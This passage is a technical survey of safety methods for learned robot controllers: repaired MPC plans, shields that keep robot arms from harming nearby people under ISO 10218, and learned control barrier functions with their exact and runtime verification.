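A program can also repair an unsafe plan instead of rejecting it. In *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) trained a network to control the water levels in two connected tanks. Of its plans, 38.56 per cent stayed within the limits. Their program approximates the equations with linear ones around the current plan, finds the nearest plan within the limits, and repeats this up to ten times. After these repairs, 99.92 per cent of the plans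 stayed within the limits. A plan took 1.3 milliseconds on average, compared with 140 for the solver. The proof that the repairs succeed applies only if the network's plan is close enough to a safe one.

To prove stability, they also need a bound on how far the cost function's value for a repaired plan can exceed its value for the best plan. Their sampling method gives a bound that may fail for up to 5 per cent of the states in each region. They state that this bound alone does not prove that the loop is stable or satisfies its constraints, because the system may pass through one of those states.

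An inexact model is a more serious problem for the fallback, which is safe only if the robot arrives where the model predicted. In the lane-keeping example, a plan may bring the car right up to the kerb without touching it. If a gust then moves the car 1 centimetre sideways, the rest of the plan takes it over the kerb. Planning with a tube would allow for the gust, but it would require stricter limits. Hose and colleagues leave model errors to future work.

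### The impact wrench and other hardware

An impact wrench tightens bolts with a spring-driven hammer that strikes up to 40 times a second. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025) designed an MPC that chooses the motor torque every millisecond. The hammer should meet its target squarely and travel no more than 12 millimetres, or it hits the end of its groove and causes harmful vibration. They improved the MPC's model with measurements from the real tool, then trained a network with five layers of 50 neurons on 1.5 million MPC solutions.

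They validated the network with Hertneck's method. In 97.99 per cent of 35,000 simulated runs, its outputs stayed within 2 per cent of the MPC's throughout, so the true proportion is at least 97.1 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. The network is therefore a good copy of the MPC, but this does not show that the tool stays within its limits. They did not design the MPC to tolerate a 2 per cent error, so the method's first premise is missing. The MPC is also allowed to exceed the hammer's limit, with a penalty, and its model leaves out the impacts.

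On a desktop processor, the MPC took 116 milliseconds on average and the network took 0.24 milliseconds. The network's slowest computation took 1.64 milliseconds, longer than the 1-millisecond cycle. On the test rig, a microcontroller ran the network and the state estimation 1,000 times a second, but Benazet and colleagues give no worst-case time on the microcontroller.

The hardware experiment lasted 1.5 seconds. An ordinary speed controller ran the wrench for the first half second, then the network took over. The spring angle at impact became much steadier, though it settled at 0.16 radians instead of the intended 0.2. In simulation, the speed controller had repeatedly broken the hammer's limit while the network stayed within it. The experiment could not confirm that advantage because the load was moderate enough that the hammer stayed within its limit under both controllers.

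| Work | Guarantee for the network | Kind | Where the network ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hertneck and colleagues | Stable and within limits in 99% of runs | Statistical | Simulation |
| Alsmeier and colleagues | Stable and within limits | Deterministic, if the Lipschitz and smoothness conditions hold | Simulation |
| Hose and colleagues | Within limits and converging, with the filter | Deterministic, for an exact model | Simulation |
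| Clement and colleagues | Within limits and converging, with the filter | Deterministic, for an exact model | Simulation |
| Nubert and colleagues | None completed | – | Real arm |
| Benazet and colleagues | Close to the MPC in 97% of runs | Statistical | Simulation and real wrench |

Two of the networks ran on hardware, but those with a safety guarantee ran only in simulation. Nubert and colleagues' robust MPC came closest to a guarantee tested on hardware, with a deterministic proof that depends on the disturbance bound they measured.

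*Parameter-Adaptive Approximate MPC* (2024) shows how much model errors can affect the control of real machines. Its network takes the machine's masses, friction and motor constants as extra inputs, so one network can control different cart-poles. With the right values, it swung the pole up on two real machines. When it controlled one machine using the other's values, the pole kept spinning or the cart exceeded its limits. Even with the right values, the carts came to rest away from their target because the model left out some of the friction in the pole's bearing.

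## Shields for learned robot arms working beside people

A proof about the whole control loop of an arm working beside a person would have to model the person, and nobody has equations that predict what a person will do next. Researchers therefore add a safety filter, called a shield, to the arm's policy, which is the network that chooses its movements. They prove that the arm always has a safe stop available that the shield has already checked, and leave the policy itself unverified.

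Hose and colleagues' filter for a simulated quadcopter had a similar fallback, but their proof did not cover moving obstacles. A person can reach into an arm's path at any moment, so the shield checks each stop against every place the person could get to before the arm stops moving.

### What counts as safe near a person

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain that its 2011 edition did not address robots that work with people. In 2016, a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, set limits on force, pressure and speed for these robots, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes much of that specification.

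These documents allow two notions of safety. Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm must be at rest before a person can touch it, though the person may still walk into the stationary arm. Under power and force limiting, the arm may touch someone while moving, as long as the force, pressure or energy of the contact stays below a limit for pain or injury. An arm that sorts parts next to a worker can always stop before contact, but one that takes a block out of someone's hand can't, so it needs the contact limits.

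### One cycle of the shield

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a shield that stops a six-joint arm before contact. The policy acts five times a second and the shield 250 times a second. A cycle works like this:

1. The policy proposes a goal, a set of joint angles up to 0.4 radians (23 degrees) from the current ones.
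2. A planner computes a smooth motion to the goal. The shield takes the next 4 milliseconds of it and adds a stopping motion, which brakes along the same path as hard as the manufacturer allows.
3. From the measured positions of the person's joints and an assumed top speed, the shield computes all the space the person could occupy before the arm comes to rest.
4. The shield encloses the person's possible positions and the arm's planned positions in capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) and looks for overlaps. Two capsules overlap if the distance between their centre lines is less than the sum of their radii, so this is quick to check.
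5. If nothing overlaps, the arm carries out the 4 milliseconds of motion and keeps the new stop in reserve. Otherwise it follows the last stop that passed.

The guarantee follows by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose it has a verified stop at some step. If the next check passes, the arm moves on and has a new verified stop. If the check fails, the arm follows the old stop, which is still valid because the earlier check covered everything the person could do in the meantime. Once at rest, the arm stays there until a new motion passes. Like the proof for Hose and colleagues' filter, this proof holds for any policy.

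The distance the arm must keep from a person depends mostly on how long the arm takes to stop. The joints of Thumm and Althoff's arm turn at up to 2 radians per second and brake at 10 radians per second squared, so they stop in about 0.2 seconds. In that time, a person moving at an assumed 1.6 metres per second covers 32 centimetres. A braking joint turns another 0.2 radians, which moves a gripper 0.8 metres from the joint by 16 centimetres. The shield therefore needs to keep about half a metre between the person and the gripper, plus an allowance for measurement error. At half the joint speed, the person covers 16 centimetres and the gripper 4, so 20 centimetres plus the allowance is enough.

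Frequent checking also shortens the distance. If the shield ran only when the policy chose a new goal, it would have to allow for another 0.2 seconds of motion before each stop, during which the person could come 0.32 metres closer.

### What a policy learns behind a shield

Thumm and Althoff trained policies with and without the shield in simulation. The simulated person followed a motion-capture recording of someone walking up to a table and using a wrench, with small random changes in position and timing.

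With random goals, the unshielded policy hit the person in about 20 per cent of episodes, or roughly 1,200 times in a training run of 6,000 episodes. Under the shielded policy, the moving arm never hit the person, though the person walked into the stationary arm in about 10 per cent of episodes. Both policies eventually reached the goal in about 65 per cent of episodes, and the unshielded policy learned slightly faster. Most of the shielded policy's failures happened because the person was standing in the way.

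In another experiment, the person always blocked the shortest path. The unshielded policy collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of them later, and it never learned to get past the person. The shielded policy learned to go around. One reason is that a collision ended the episode, but when the shield stopped the arm, the episode continued and the policy could keep learning.

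The unshielded policy was a weak baseline, though. It lost a point for every step before reaching the goal, so it lost 10 points by hitting the person after ten steps and 100 by waiting out a full episode. Thumm and Althoff report that a large penalty for collisions did not help.

During training, the learner recorded the goal it had proposed and what happened next, including any stop. In this training data, moving towards a person only makes the arm halt, which wastes time. The policy learns to keep away from people only because approaching them causes delays, so removing the shield after training would be unsafe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares this way of training with others, in which the learner records the action that the shield substituted, records both actions, or receives a penalty when the shield intervenes.

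Penalties for shield interventions are hard to set. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tried several on a simulated mobile robot. Subtracting 0.01 from the reward for each intervention changed nothing, while subtracting 0.1 produced a policy that avoided interventions above all else and did its task badly.

They had more success changing the goal early. Before the arm starts moving, their program checks the whole motion to the goal and the stop that follows. If the check fails, the program tries random goals until one passes, or looks for a safe goal near the original. For a simulated arm next to a person, this cut emergency stops from 2.5 per cent of steps to about 0.25 per cent, or from ten per full-length episode to one. Picking random goals did not reduce performance, and picking a nearby goal reduced it a little.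 They also ran the policies on a real six-joint Schunk arm, but show this in a video and give no success rates.

### Allowing gentle contact

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) introduced SARA shield, which keeps the same cycle but allows some contacts. If the arm and a person could touch, the shield still allows a motion as long as the arm's kinetic energy at the moment of contact would be below a limit. The limit depends on the part of the body, the shape of the tool and whether the arm could trap the person against something.

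A hand that can move away absorbs much less of a blow than a hand pinned to a table. To allow the higher limit, the shield has to rule out trapping in one of these ways:

- the hand cannot reach the table during that interval;
- the gap between arm and table stays wider than the hand; or
- every part of the arm is moving away from the table's surfaces.

It makes similar checks for a hand caught between two parts of the arm. If two hands could be on top of each other, it adds their thicknesses and uses the stricter of their limits.

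The table shows some of the limits. The speeds in brackets are for an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms, the value the group calculated for their arm in one test.

| Contact | Trapped | Free to move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand, blunt tool | 0.49 J (0.48 m/s) | 0.49 J (0.48 m/s) |
| Hand, edged tool | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.42 m/s) |
| Hand, wedge-shaped tool | 0.05 J (0.15 m/s) | 2.0 J (0.97 m/s) |
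| Chest, edged tool | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.2 J (0.31 m/s) |
| Face, edged tool | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.11 J (0.23 m/s) |

With an edged tool, the arm can move four times as fast near a free hand as near a trapped one. A single slow speed is not enough, because even in the standard's reduced-speed mode of 0.25 metres per second, this arm carries 0.13 joules, more than six times the limit for pressing an edge into a trapped hand.

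The limits allow a wedge to strike a free hand with four times the energy allowed for a blunt tool. This seems backwards, but it is probably because the two limits are based on different harms. The blunt limits come from the standard, and studies of blunt contact mostly record when people begin to feel pain. The limits for sharp tools on a free hand come from a study of skin damage that used animal dewclaws in place of human hands. A contact within the limits could therefore hurt without breaking the skin.

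To measure how much the shield slows the arm, the group recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws. They then simulated an arm moving back and forth through the same space and calculated how much of its full-speed path it completed with a blunt tool:

| Rule | Share of the path completed |
| --- | --- |
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
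| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop just before contact is possible | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapped | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

A test on the real Schunk arm gave 93.7 per cent for SARA shield and 55.9 per cent for stopping before contact. The arm followed a fixed path in both tests, so the tests measure the shield's efficiency but not how a learned policy performs with it.

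The group also tested contact forces by having the arm press tools of four shapes against a certified force sensor, set up to imitate five parts of the body. No measured force exceeded its limit. For free contacts, the arm hit a pendulum, and the group calculated the energy from how high it swung. These energies also stayed below the limits, but this is weaker evidence, because a pendulum absorbs all of the arm's energy only if the masses match and the collision is perfectly elastic. At higher speeds the pendulum gained much less energy than the limit, and the group suspects that the collisions were not elastic.

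### Shielded policies on a real arm

The best hardware evidence for shielded policies comes from Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*. They trained diffusion policies on 50 human demonstrations per task and ran them on a Franka arm. For the handover task they also used SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to sort blocks while a person took some away, take a block from a moving hand, and put a fork into a mouth. It did 30 runs of each combination with the shield and 30 without:

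| Task and policy | Success without shield | Success with shield | Time in an unsafe state without shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

The shielded runs had no violations, and the shield barely reduced the success rate. The last column counts unsafe states, in which the computed sets allowed a harmful contact, rather than injuries. The shield uses the same kind of computed sets, so the lack of violations is good evidence that the software works but not that its assumptions about people are right.

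Unlike Thumm and Althoff's policies, the ones Römer and colleagues used were trained without a shield. A shield that pushes the arm off its path could move it into positions missing from the demonstrations, where an imitating policy often fails. Römer and colleagues' shield therefore only brakes the arm along the path the policy chose. They also left speed out of the policy's inputs, so that slowing the arm would not give the policy unfamiliar inputs. In the sorting task, the arm succeeded in only 43 per cent of runs with a filter based on a control barrier function, which steers the arm away from the person.

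The feeding runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth. The energy limit was 0.001 joules, chosen to protect the eye. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms would reach that limit at about 2 centimetres per second. The group also tried the task on a real person but reported no measurements.

### A fixed energy limit for handovers

Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) use a simpler safeguard in *ContactRL*. They trained a policy to take small objects from an open palm and rewarded it for keeping the contact force below 50 newtons. In simulation, a policy rewarded only for reaching the hand broke this limit in 52 per cent of runs. Adding rewards for gentle contact, smooth motion and a slow final approach reduced the rate to about 0.2 per cent.

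On the real arm, they added a barrier on kinetic energy:

½mv² ≤ 0.30 joules.

If the policy commands a higher speed, the program scales it down and keeps the direction. With their value of 0.93 kilograms for m, the maximum speed is 0.80 metres per second wherever the person is.

In 360 handovers with twelve people, the force stayed below 10 newtons every time and below 7 newtons in 95 per cent of trials. These results are encouraging, but the group had told participants to be careful, and some helped the arm by moving their hands to complete the pickup. In separate trials, only half of the arm's reaches ended within a centimetre of the target. The group did not test the policy without the barrier on people, so it is unclear how much the barrier contributed.

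The proof has a gap between energy and force. A mass of 0.93 kilograms is about what the gripper alone weighs, and a moving arm adds to it. With an effective mass of 2 kilograms, the top speed would give 0.65 joules. The force also depends on how stiff the contact is. The formula that Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues take from the standard for a trapped body part is

F = √(2KE),

where K is the stiffness and E the energy. For 0.30 joules to produce at most 50 newtons, K can't exceed about 4.2 newtons per millimetre. Mulkana and colleagues argue that limiting energy also limits force, but they don't bound the stiffness.

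### Predicting the person's movement

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) try to make stopping before contact less disruptive. Their filter predicts the smallest distance between person and arm during an emergency stop, and keeps it above 25 centimetres. The prediction assumes that the person's measured acceleration stays constant until the arm has stopped.

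Suppose the arm approaches at 0.5 metres per second and the person at 1.6. The arm takes 0.15 seconds to react and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, so it stops in 0.35 seconds and 12.5 centimetres. In that time, a person moving at constant speed covers 56 centimetres, so the filter requires a starting distance of about 94 centimetres, including a margin of about 25. If the person is slowing down by 4 metres per second squared, the filter predicts that they will move only 31.5 centimetres, and the required distance falls to 69. But if the person stops slowing down just after the measurement, they come 24.5 centimetres closer than predicted, which uses up almost the whole margin.

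In 15,000 seconds of simulated work, a robot arm completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task with a standard industrial filter. With Parma and colleagues' filter, which could both steer the arm away and slow it along its path, the arm completed 789 laps and reached 93 per cent of the waypoints. With a version that could only steer it away, the arm completed 994 laps but reached just 63 per cent of the waypoints.

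Parma and colleagues also tested their filter on a real UR10e arm. When a person approached quickly, the predicted distance sometimes fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards them, because the arm could not reverse fast enough. They suggest a larger margin. Thumm and Althoff's shield avoids this problem by planning for the fastest allowed approach, whatever the person seems to be doing. Parma and colleagues' filter corrected a conventional controller, so their results are not evidence about learned policies.

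### Where the assumptions could fail

All of these methods depend on measuring where the person is. SARA shield allows for a bounded measurement error and delay. A delay of 0.1 seconds adds 16 centimetres of uncertainty about the position of someone moving at 1.6 metres per second. The SARA shield group measured people's positions with a motion-tracking system. Parma and colleagues used a stereo camera with a radar sensor as a backup, and note that certified systems for tracking people are now on sale. An error bound does not help if the tracker misses a hand completely, because the shield then leaves that hand out of the check.

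The assumed top speed of a person is a convention. Thumm and Althoff use 2 metres per second and the SARA shield paper uses 1.6, and both cite ISO 13855. Someone who lunges to catch a falling tool can move a hand faster than either. If the robot takes 0.2 seconds to stop, each extra metre per second of human speed adds 20 centimetres to the distance the shield needs.

SARA shield also assumes that people do not move into a harmful contact. It allows for a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second when predicting where they could be, but calculates the contact energy from the arm's motion alone. If an arm moving at 0.3 metres per second meets a hand moving towards it at 1.6, the impact has about 40 times the energy of one with a still hand. Most methods that limit contact energy make the same assumption.

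The stopping time depends on the arm moving as planned. Thumm and Althoff assume it follows the planned motion exactly. SARA shield allows for a bounded tracking error. The group cites earlier work to show that such a bound is possible, but does not prove one for the controller used in its experiments. A heavy object in the gripper could also lengthen the stop.

Injury limits are uncertain too. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues report large differences between studies, including one that found the standard's limits too high to prevent skin damage from sharp tools. Their own limits cover only the first half second of a contact. For longer pressing, they rely on a force sensor that makes the arm react within 100 milliseconds. One proof rarely covers both free motion and contact. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that the equations change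 abruptly when an arm touches something, so a Lyapunov or barrier function that is valid in free motion may fail once contact begins. A massage robot, which presses on someone continuously, would need a different guarantee.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) calls the conflict between flexible learned behaviour and deterministic safety certification a core barrier to using these models in factories. A shield could help, because an assessor would not have to certify the policy. The SARA shield group calls its method certifiable but does not report a certification. ISO 10218 does not apply outside factories. Hartmann and colleagues list medical robots, service robots for the public and household products among its exclusions, so a feeding robot in a care home would have to meet other rules.

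## Learned control barrier functions as safety filters

The shields for robot arms plan a complete stop at every step and check it against everything a person could do. A control barrier function condenses that check into a single number, h(x), which is non-negative on a safe set of states. A filter keeps the robot in the set by limiting how fast h may fall. The filter needs only the value and slope of h at the current state, so it runs quickly. Finding a suitable h is much harder, and researchers now train neural networks to do it.

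### The barrier condition

Suppose the plant is x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. Then h changes at the rate

h′ = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u),

where ∇h is the vector of partial derivatives of h. The function h is a control barrier function if it is negative at every unsafe state, and if every state with h(x) ≥ 0 has at least one allowed command for which

h′ ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = γh for a positive number γ. The condition lets h fall quickly deep inside the safe set, where h is large. The allowed rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the edge, where h = 0, so the robot can't leave the set.

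The filter takes the policy's proposed command, u_des, and finds the allowed command u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖² while meeting the barrier condition. Because the condition is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. As with the arm shields, the proof concerns the filter, so the policy can be any network.

Take a robot at distance d from a wall, approaching at speed v, with brakes that can slow it by a = 2 metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so a natural choice is

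h = d − v²/(2a).

At 2 metres and 1.5 metres per second, h is about 1.44. If u is the acceleration towards the wall, then h′ = −v(1 + u/a). With γ = 1, the condition allows at most u = −0.08, so the filter changes a command to speed up into very slight braking. With γ = 2, the limit is u = 1.83, and most commands pass unchanged. At the edge of the safe set, both values of γ require full braking. Full braking always makes h′ zero, so an allowed command exists in every safe state and this h is a valid barrier.

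### Why researchers train barriers

Hand-written barriers often start from distance alone. The choice h = d does not work because its rate of change, −v, does not include the command. The standard fix, a high-order control barrier function, uses kd − v, which makes the permitted speed proportional to the distance. With k = 1, a robot 5 metres from the wall may travel at 5 metres per second, but it then needs 6.25 metres to stop. With a smaller k, the same problem occurs farther from the wall. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) shows that for this system the only valid choice is k = 0, which forbids all movement towards the wall. It also notes that many papers on barrier functions ignore the limits of the motors.

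The braking formula stays within the limit because a robot moving in a straight line has one obvious way to stop. A drone must tilt before it can brake sideways, and a car may be able to steer around something it can't stop for. For such machines, engineers can compute the largest safe set on a grid, but So and colleagues consider this impractical for systems with more than five state variables.

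A neural network can represent a barrier function of many variables. The simplest way to train one is to penalise violations of the barrier condition at sampled states. However, a network that classifies every state as unsafe incurs no penalty, so engineers also have to label some states as safe. No valid barrier function fits the labels if they include a state from which a crash is unavoidable, while labelling too few states as safe makes the learned safe set small.

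So and colleagues avoid the labels. Let c(x) be the current safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. For any policy π, they define h(x) as the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it follows π from x. (They use the opposite sign.) While the robot follows π, h can't fall, because the remaining path is part of the original path and so can't have a smaller minimum margin. The command from π therefore always satisfies the barrier condition. If π brakes at full strength, the smallest distance to the wall is d − v²/(2a), the same h as before.

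To train the network, So and colleagues simulate π and divide the runs into segments. The network's value at the start of a segment should equal the lowest margin during the segment or the network's value at the end, whichever is smaller. A network that outputs the same very low number everywhere also satisfies this rule, so training starts with a short horizon and gradually lengthens it. They then treat the filtered policy as the new π and repeat the process. If h is exact, the filtered policy is safe wherever the old one was, so the safe set never shrinks.

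The test used a simulated pair of quadrotors with twelve state variables in total. The original policy flew them in circles and did not account for any constraint. After two rounds, the share of unsafe starting states was close to zero, 90 per cent lower than with the next-best method.

In the hardware test, So and colleagues flew two drones with Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, as a moving obstacle. The drones had to avoid Spot and stay within communication range of each other. The filter changed the velocity commands of a policy that did neither, and the drones met both requirements. The researchers don't report how many runs they did. They did not verify the barrier, and they stress that they can't claim any safety guarantee without verification. Their theorem applies to the exact h, but the drones flew with a network's estimate of it.

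### Exact checks for ReLU networks

A trained barrier is only a candidate until someone checks the barrier condition at every relevant state. Sampling, as in the tests of learned safe sets for the F1Tenth car, can only bound the share of states that fail. In some ways the full check is easier than verifying a closed loop. It covers a single instant instead of hundreds of steps, and it leaves out the policy because a suitable command only has to exist. It can also be limited to states where h = 0, since the robot can only leave the set through its boundary.

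An exact check is possible for ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, h = w · x + r, so the edge of the safe set consists of flat pieces, each with its own w. On every piece, each state needs an allowed command with

w · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ 0.

A ReLU barrier function divides the state space into pieces and is linear on each one. In *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023) find all the pieces that meet the boundary of the set the function defines. They run an optimiser on each to look for a boundary state where no command keeps the system in the set. They also check that the set contains no unsafe states.

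The places where pieces meet need a separate check. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two state variables:

x₁′ = x₁ + u

x₂′ = −x₁ + 5x₂

The candidate barrier is h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, so the safe set is a diamond. The command u is unlimited and affects h on all four sides, so each side passes when checked on its own. But at the top corner, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the state moves upwards at a rate of 5 whatever the command. Staying within the upper-right side there requires u to be at most −5, and staying within the upper-left side requires u to be at least 5. No command satisfies both, so the state leaves the set. A random sample of the boundary would almost certainly miss this single point.

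Testing a barrier without assuming a particular policy also prevents false alarms. A barrier for a small aircraft avoiding a tree trunk failed an older test that assumed a particular steering policy. At the failing state, the barrier value h was only 0.003, and the policy made it fall at 1.3 per second. Flying straight on would have made h rise slightly, so the barrier was sound and a filter could have corrected the policy.

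The number of pieces largely determines how long the check takes. For a spacecraft with six state variables and a barrier network with three layers of 32 neurons, the edge had 207,405 pieces, and the check took 3.9 hours. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number during training by penalising networks whose on-off patterns vary a lot along the edge. For one spacecraft network, this cut the number of pieces from about 6,400 to 627 without shrinking the safe set.

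Their verifier also finds the pieces more efficiently. It starts from one piece and switches one neuron at a time to find the neighbours. It then tries simple tests that are enough to prove a piece safe, and runs the full optimisation only if they fail. The table compares total times on the same networks:

| System | State variables | Layers and neurons per layer | Pieces | 2023 method | SEEV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
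| Standard test equations | 2 | 2 × 512 | 15 | 631 s | 3.3 s |
| Aircraft and tree trunk | 3 | 4 × 16 | 136 | 36.7 s | 0.65 s |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 4 × 8 | 4,918 | 299 s | 60.1 s |
| Larger test equations | 8 | 4 × 16 | 3,984 | over 3 hours | 22.4 s |

All of these systems are simulated. Zhang, Gao and colleagues write that higher dimensions remain difficult and that exactly checking networks without ReLU neurons is an open problem. Their exact checks therefore don't cover the networks So and colleagues trained, which have three layers of 256 neurons and use the tanh function instead of ReLU. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives another necessary and sufficient condition for a ReLU network to be a valid barrier, and an algorithm that can prove a barrier valid or find violations.

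### Checking only the states ahead

A robot visits very few of the states that a full check of its barrier covers. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) therefore check the barrier while the robot is running.

At each step, their monitor uses the current state and the limits on the commands to compute every state the machine could reach within a chosen time. If this set contains no unsafe state, the check for that step is complete. Otherwise, the monitor finds the pieces of the barrier's edge that lie inside the set and tests the condition on each. If any piece fails, the monitor triggers a backup controller.

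In tests on a simulated satellite with six state variables that sends a command every 0.1 seconds, the monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average to look up to 20 seconds ahead. One of the barriers tested had eight layers of 16 neurons, and SEEV had failed to finish checking it in two hours. The monitor reported a violation in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 of them when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Many of these warnings may have been unnecessary, because the longer look-ahead covers many states that the satellite would never reach.

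The monitor's guarantee holds only if every check finishes on time, which an average check time can't establish. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a state close to the edge may need many more checks, and that the backup controller may then start too late. The prediction also relies on the same model as the barrier, so a wrong model makes both unreliable.

### A barrier that reads a lidar

*Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* by Harms, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) trains a barrier for a quadrotor without a map. The barrier's inputs are 32 lidar distances and the drone's horizontal position and velocity. The barrier condition includes the rate of change of the barrier function h, which depends on how the lidar readings will change as the drone moves, and nobody can predict those changes in an unknown place.

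They solve this by treating each scan as fixed. The scan defines a safe set around the place where the drone took it. When a new scan arrives, the filter switches to it only if the drone is already inside the new safe set. Otherwise, the filter keeps the old scan and uses the velocity to estimate how far the drone has moved since. The drone is always inside some safe set, so it is provably safe in static surroundings if h is a valid barrier for every possible scan.

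The trained network does not meet that premise. On held-out samples, it violated the rate condition 1.1 per cent of the time and classified 0.08 per cent of the obstacle states as safe. These error rates are low, but a drone that keeps heading towards an obstacle may reach the states where the network is wrong more often than random sampling would.

In the first real flight, the drone received a constant command to accelerate forwards along a hallway full of obstacles. The filter steered it around them and stopped it in front of the last one. In a forest, a human pilot tried to fly the drone into a tree trunk and a spruce, and the filter prevented both collisions. Nobody had verified the filter's barrier, and the exact methods cannot verify its network because it has 36 inputs and smooth neurons.

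### Correcting the model in flight

Even a verified barrier can fail if the model is wrong. Suppose the robot approaching the wall can really brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared. At the edge of the safe set, travelling at 1.5 metres per second, it is 56 centimetres from the wall but needs 75 centimetres to stop. It hits the wall at 0.75 metres per second, even though the filter did what the proof required.

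In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the drone's motion model with a neural network that they keep retraining during flight. The network learns the difference between the drone's modelled and measured motion. The barrier is a hand-written formula, the squared distance from an obstacle minus the square of the required distance. Conformal prediction estimates how wrong the network may be, and the filter chooses a command that satisfies the barrier condition for the worst error within that estimate.

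They flew a 38-gram Crazyflie past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second from three fans. The drone had to stay 1 metre from the centre of each obstacle:

| Filter | Time spent too close | Average distance from the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allows for the worst error, no learning | 0.06% | 27 cm |
| Older adaptive method, two versions | 53% | 6 cm |
| Network trained only in flight, two versions | 0.4% and 1.4% | 16 and 18 cm |
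| Network trained beforehand, two versions | 0.4% and 1.4% | 14 and 12 cm |

The learned correction let the drone fly closer to the obstacles than the cautious filter did, but the drone also broke the distance rule more often. In the worst version, it came about 12 centimetres too close.

Pan and colleagues set the error bound to hold with 90 per cent probability. This probability applies to one moment at a time, so in a 150-second flight the error could exceed the bound for about 15 seconds. They also calculated the errors from noisy velocity estimates, which makes the 90 per cent approximate. A stricter version avoids this approximation, but in single-obstacle simulations it kept the robot 1.1 to 2.6 metres from the obstacle on average, compared with 0.16 to 0.36 metres for the approximate version. They did not verify that the motors can always deliver a command that satisfies the barrier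 condition.

### Barriers without a neural network

The fastest barrier-filtered flights used a barrier computed in flight rather than a learned one. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, kept a human-piloted racing drone inside a virtual box at more than 100 kilometres per hour, with all the computation on a 10-gram microcontroller. Their backup controller brings the drone to a hover. At each step, the program simulates this manoeuvre from the current state and records the smallest margin. This is almost the same h that So and colleagues train a network to predict, but the drone computes it directly, so there is no training error.

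The program does not solve a quadratic program. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup command π(x):

u = λu_des + (1 − λ)π(x), where λ = 1 − e^(−βh).

Far from the boundary, λ is almost 1 and the pilot has almost full control. At h = 0, the backup controller takes over completely. The positive number β sets how late this handover happens. If the model is right and the backup controller can hold a hover once it reaches one, the barrier is proved by construction and the drone stays inside the box. However, the drone also slows down when flying parallel to a wall, whereas a quadratic program would let it fly at full speed.

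Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026) wrote a barrier for the full quadrotor equations in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*. Torques affect position only indirectly, so the researchers differentiated the distance to an obstacle four times, until the torques appeared in the barrier condition. This lets the filter control tilt directly, whereas the lidar barrier's model omits tilt.

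In 300 simulated flights among 12 to 28 obstacles, the drone never collided. It reached its goal in 84 to 89 per cent of them, and in the rest it stopped at the edge of an obstacle and stayed there. Liu and colleagues also made three real flights past nine cylinders without a collision, using motion-capture cameras. The lowest value of h in these flights was 0.003, which they convert to a clearance of 5.5 centimetres by taking the square root. But h is the squared distance minus the squared radius, so the drone was less than 1 centimetre outside the boundary, which included a safety margin around each cylinder. Liu and colleagues did not prove that a command within the thrust and torque limits always exists, so this barrier was not verified either.

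### Late commands and filters with no answer

The barrier condition applies at every instant, but a robot holds each command until the next one. Suppose the robot approaching the wall has h = 0.1, γ = 20 and a speed of 1.5 metres per second. The filter lets it accelerate at 0.67 metres per second squared. If it holds that command for 0.1 seconds, h drops to −0.10, and the robot can no longer stop in time. A smaller γ or a faster loop solves this. With γ = 2 and 250 commands per second, h falls by less than 1 per cent between commands. Liu and colleagues run their filter at that rate and call the effect of sampling negligible, which is plausible in their case.

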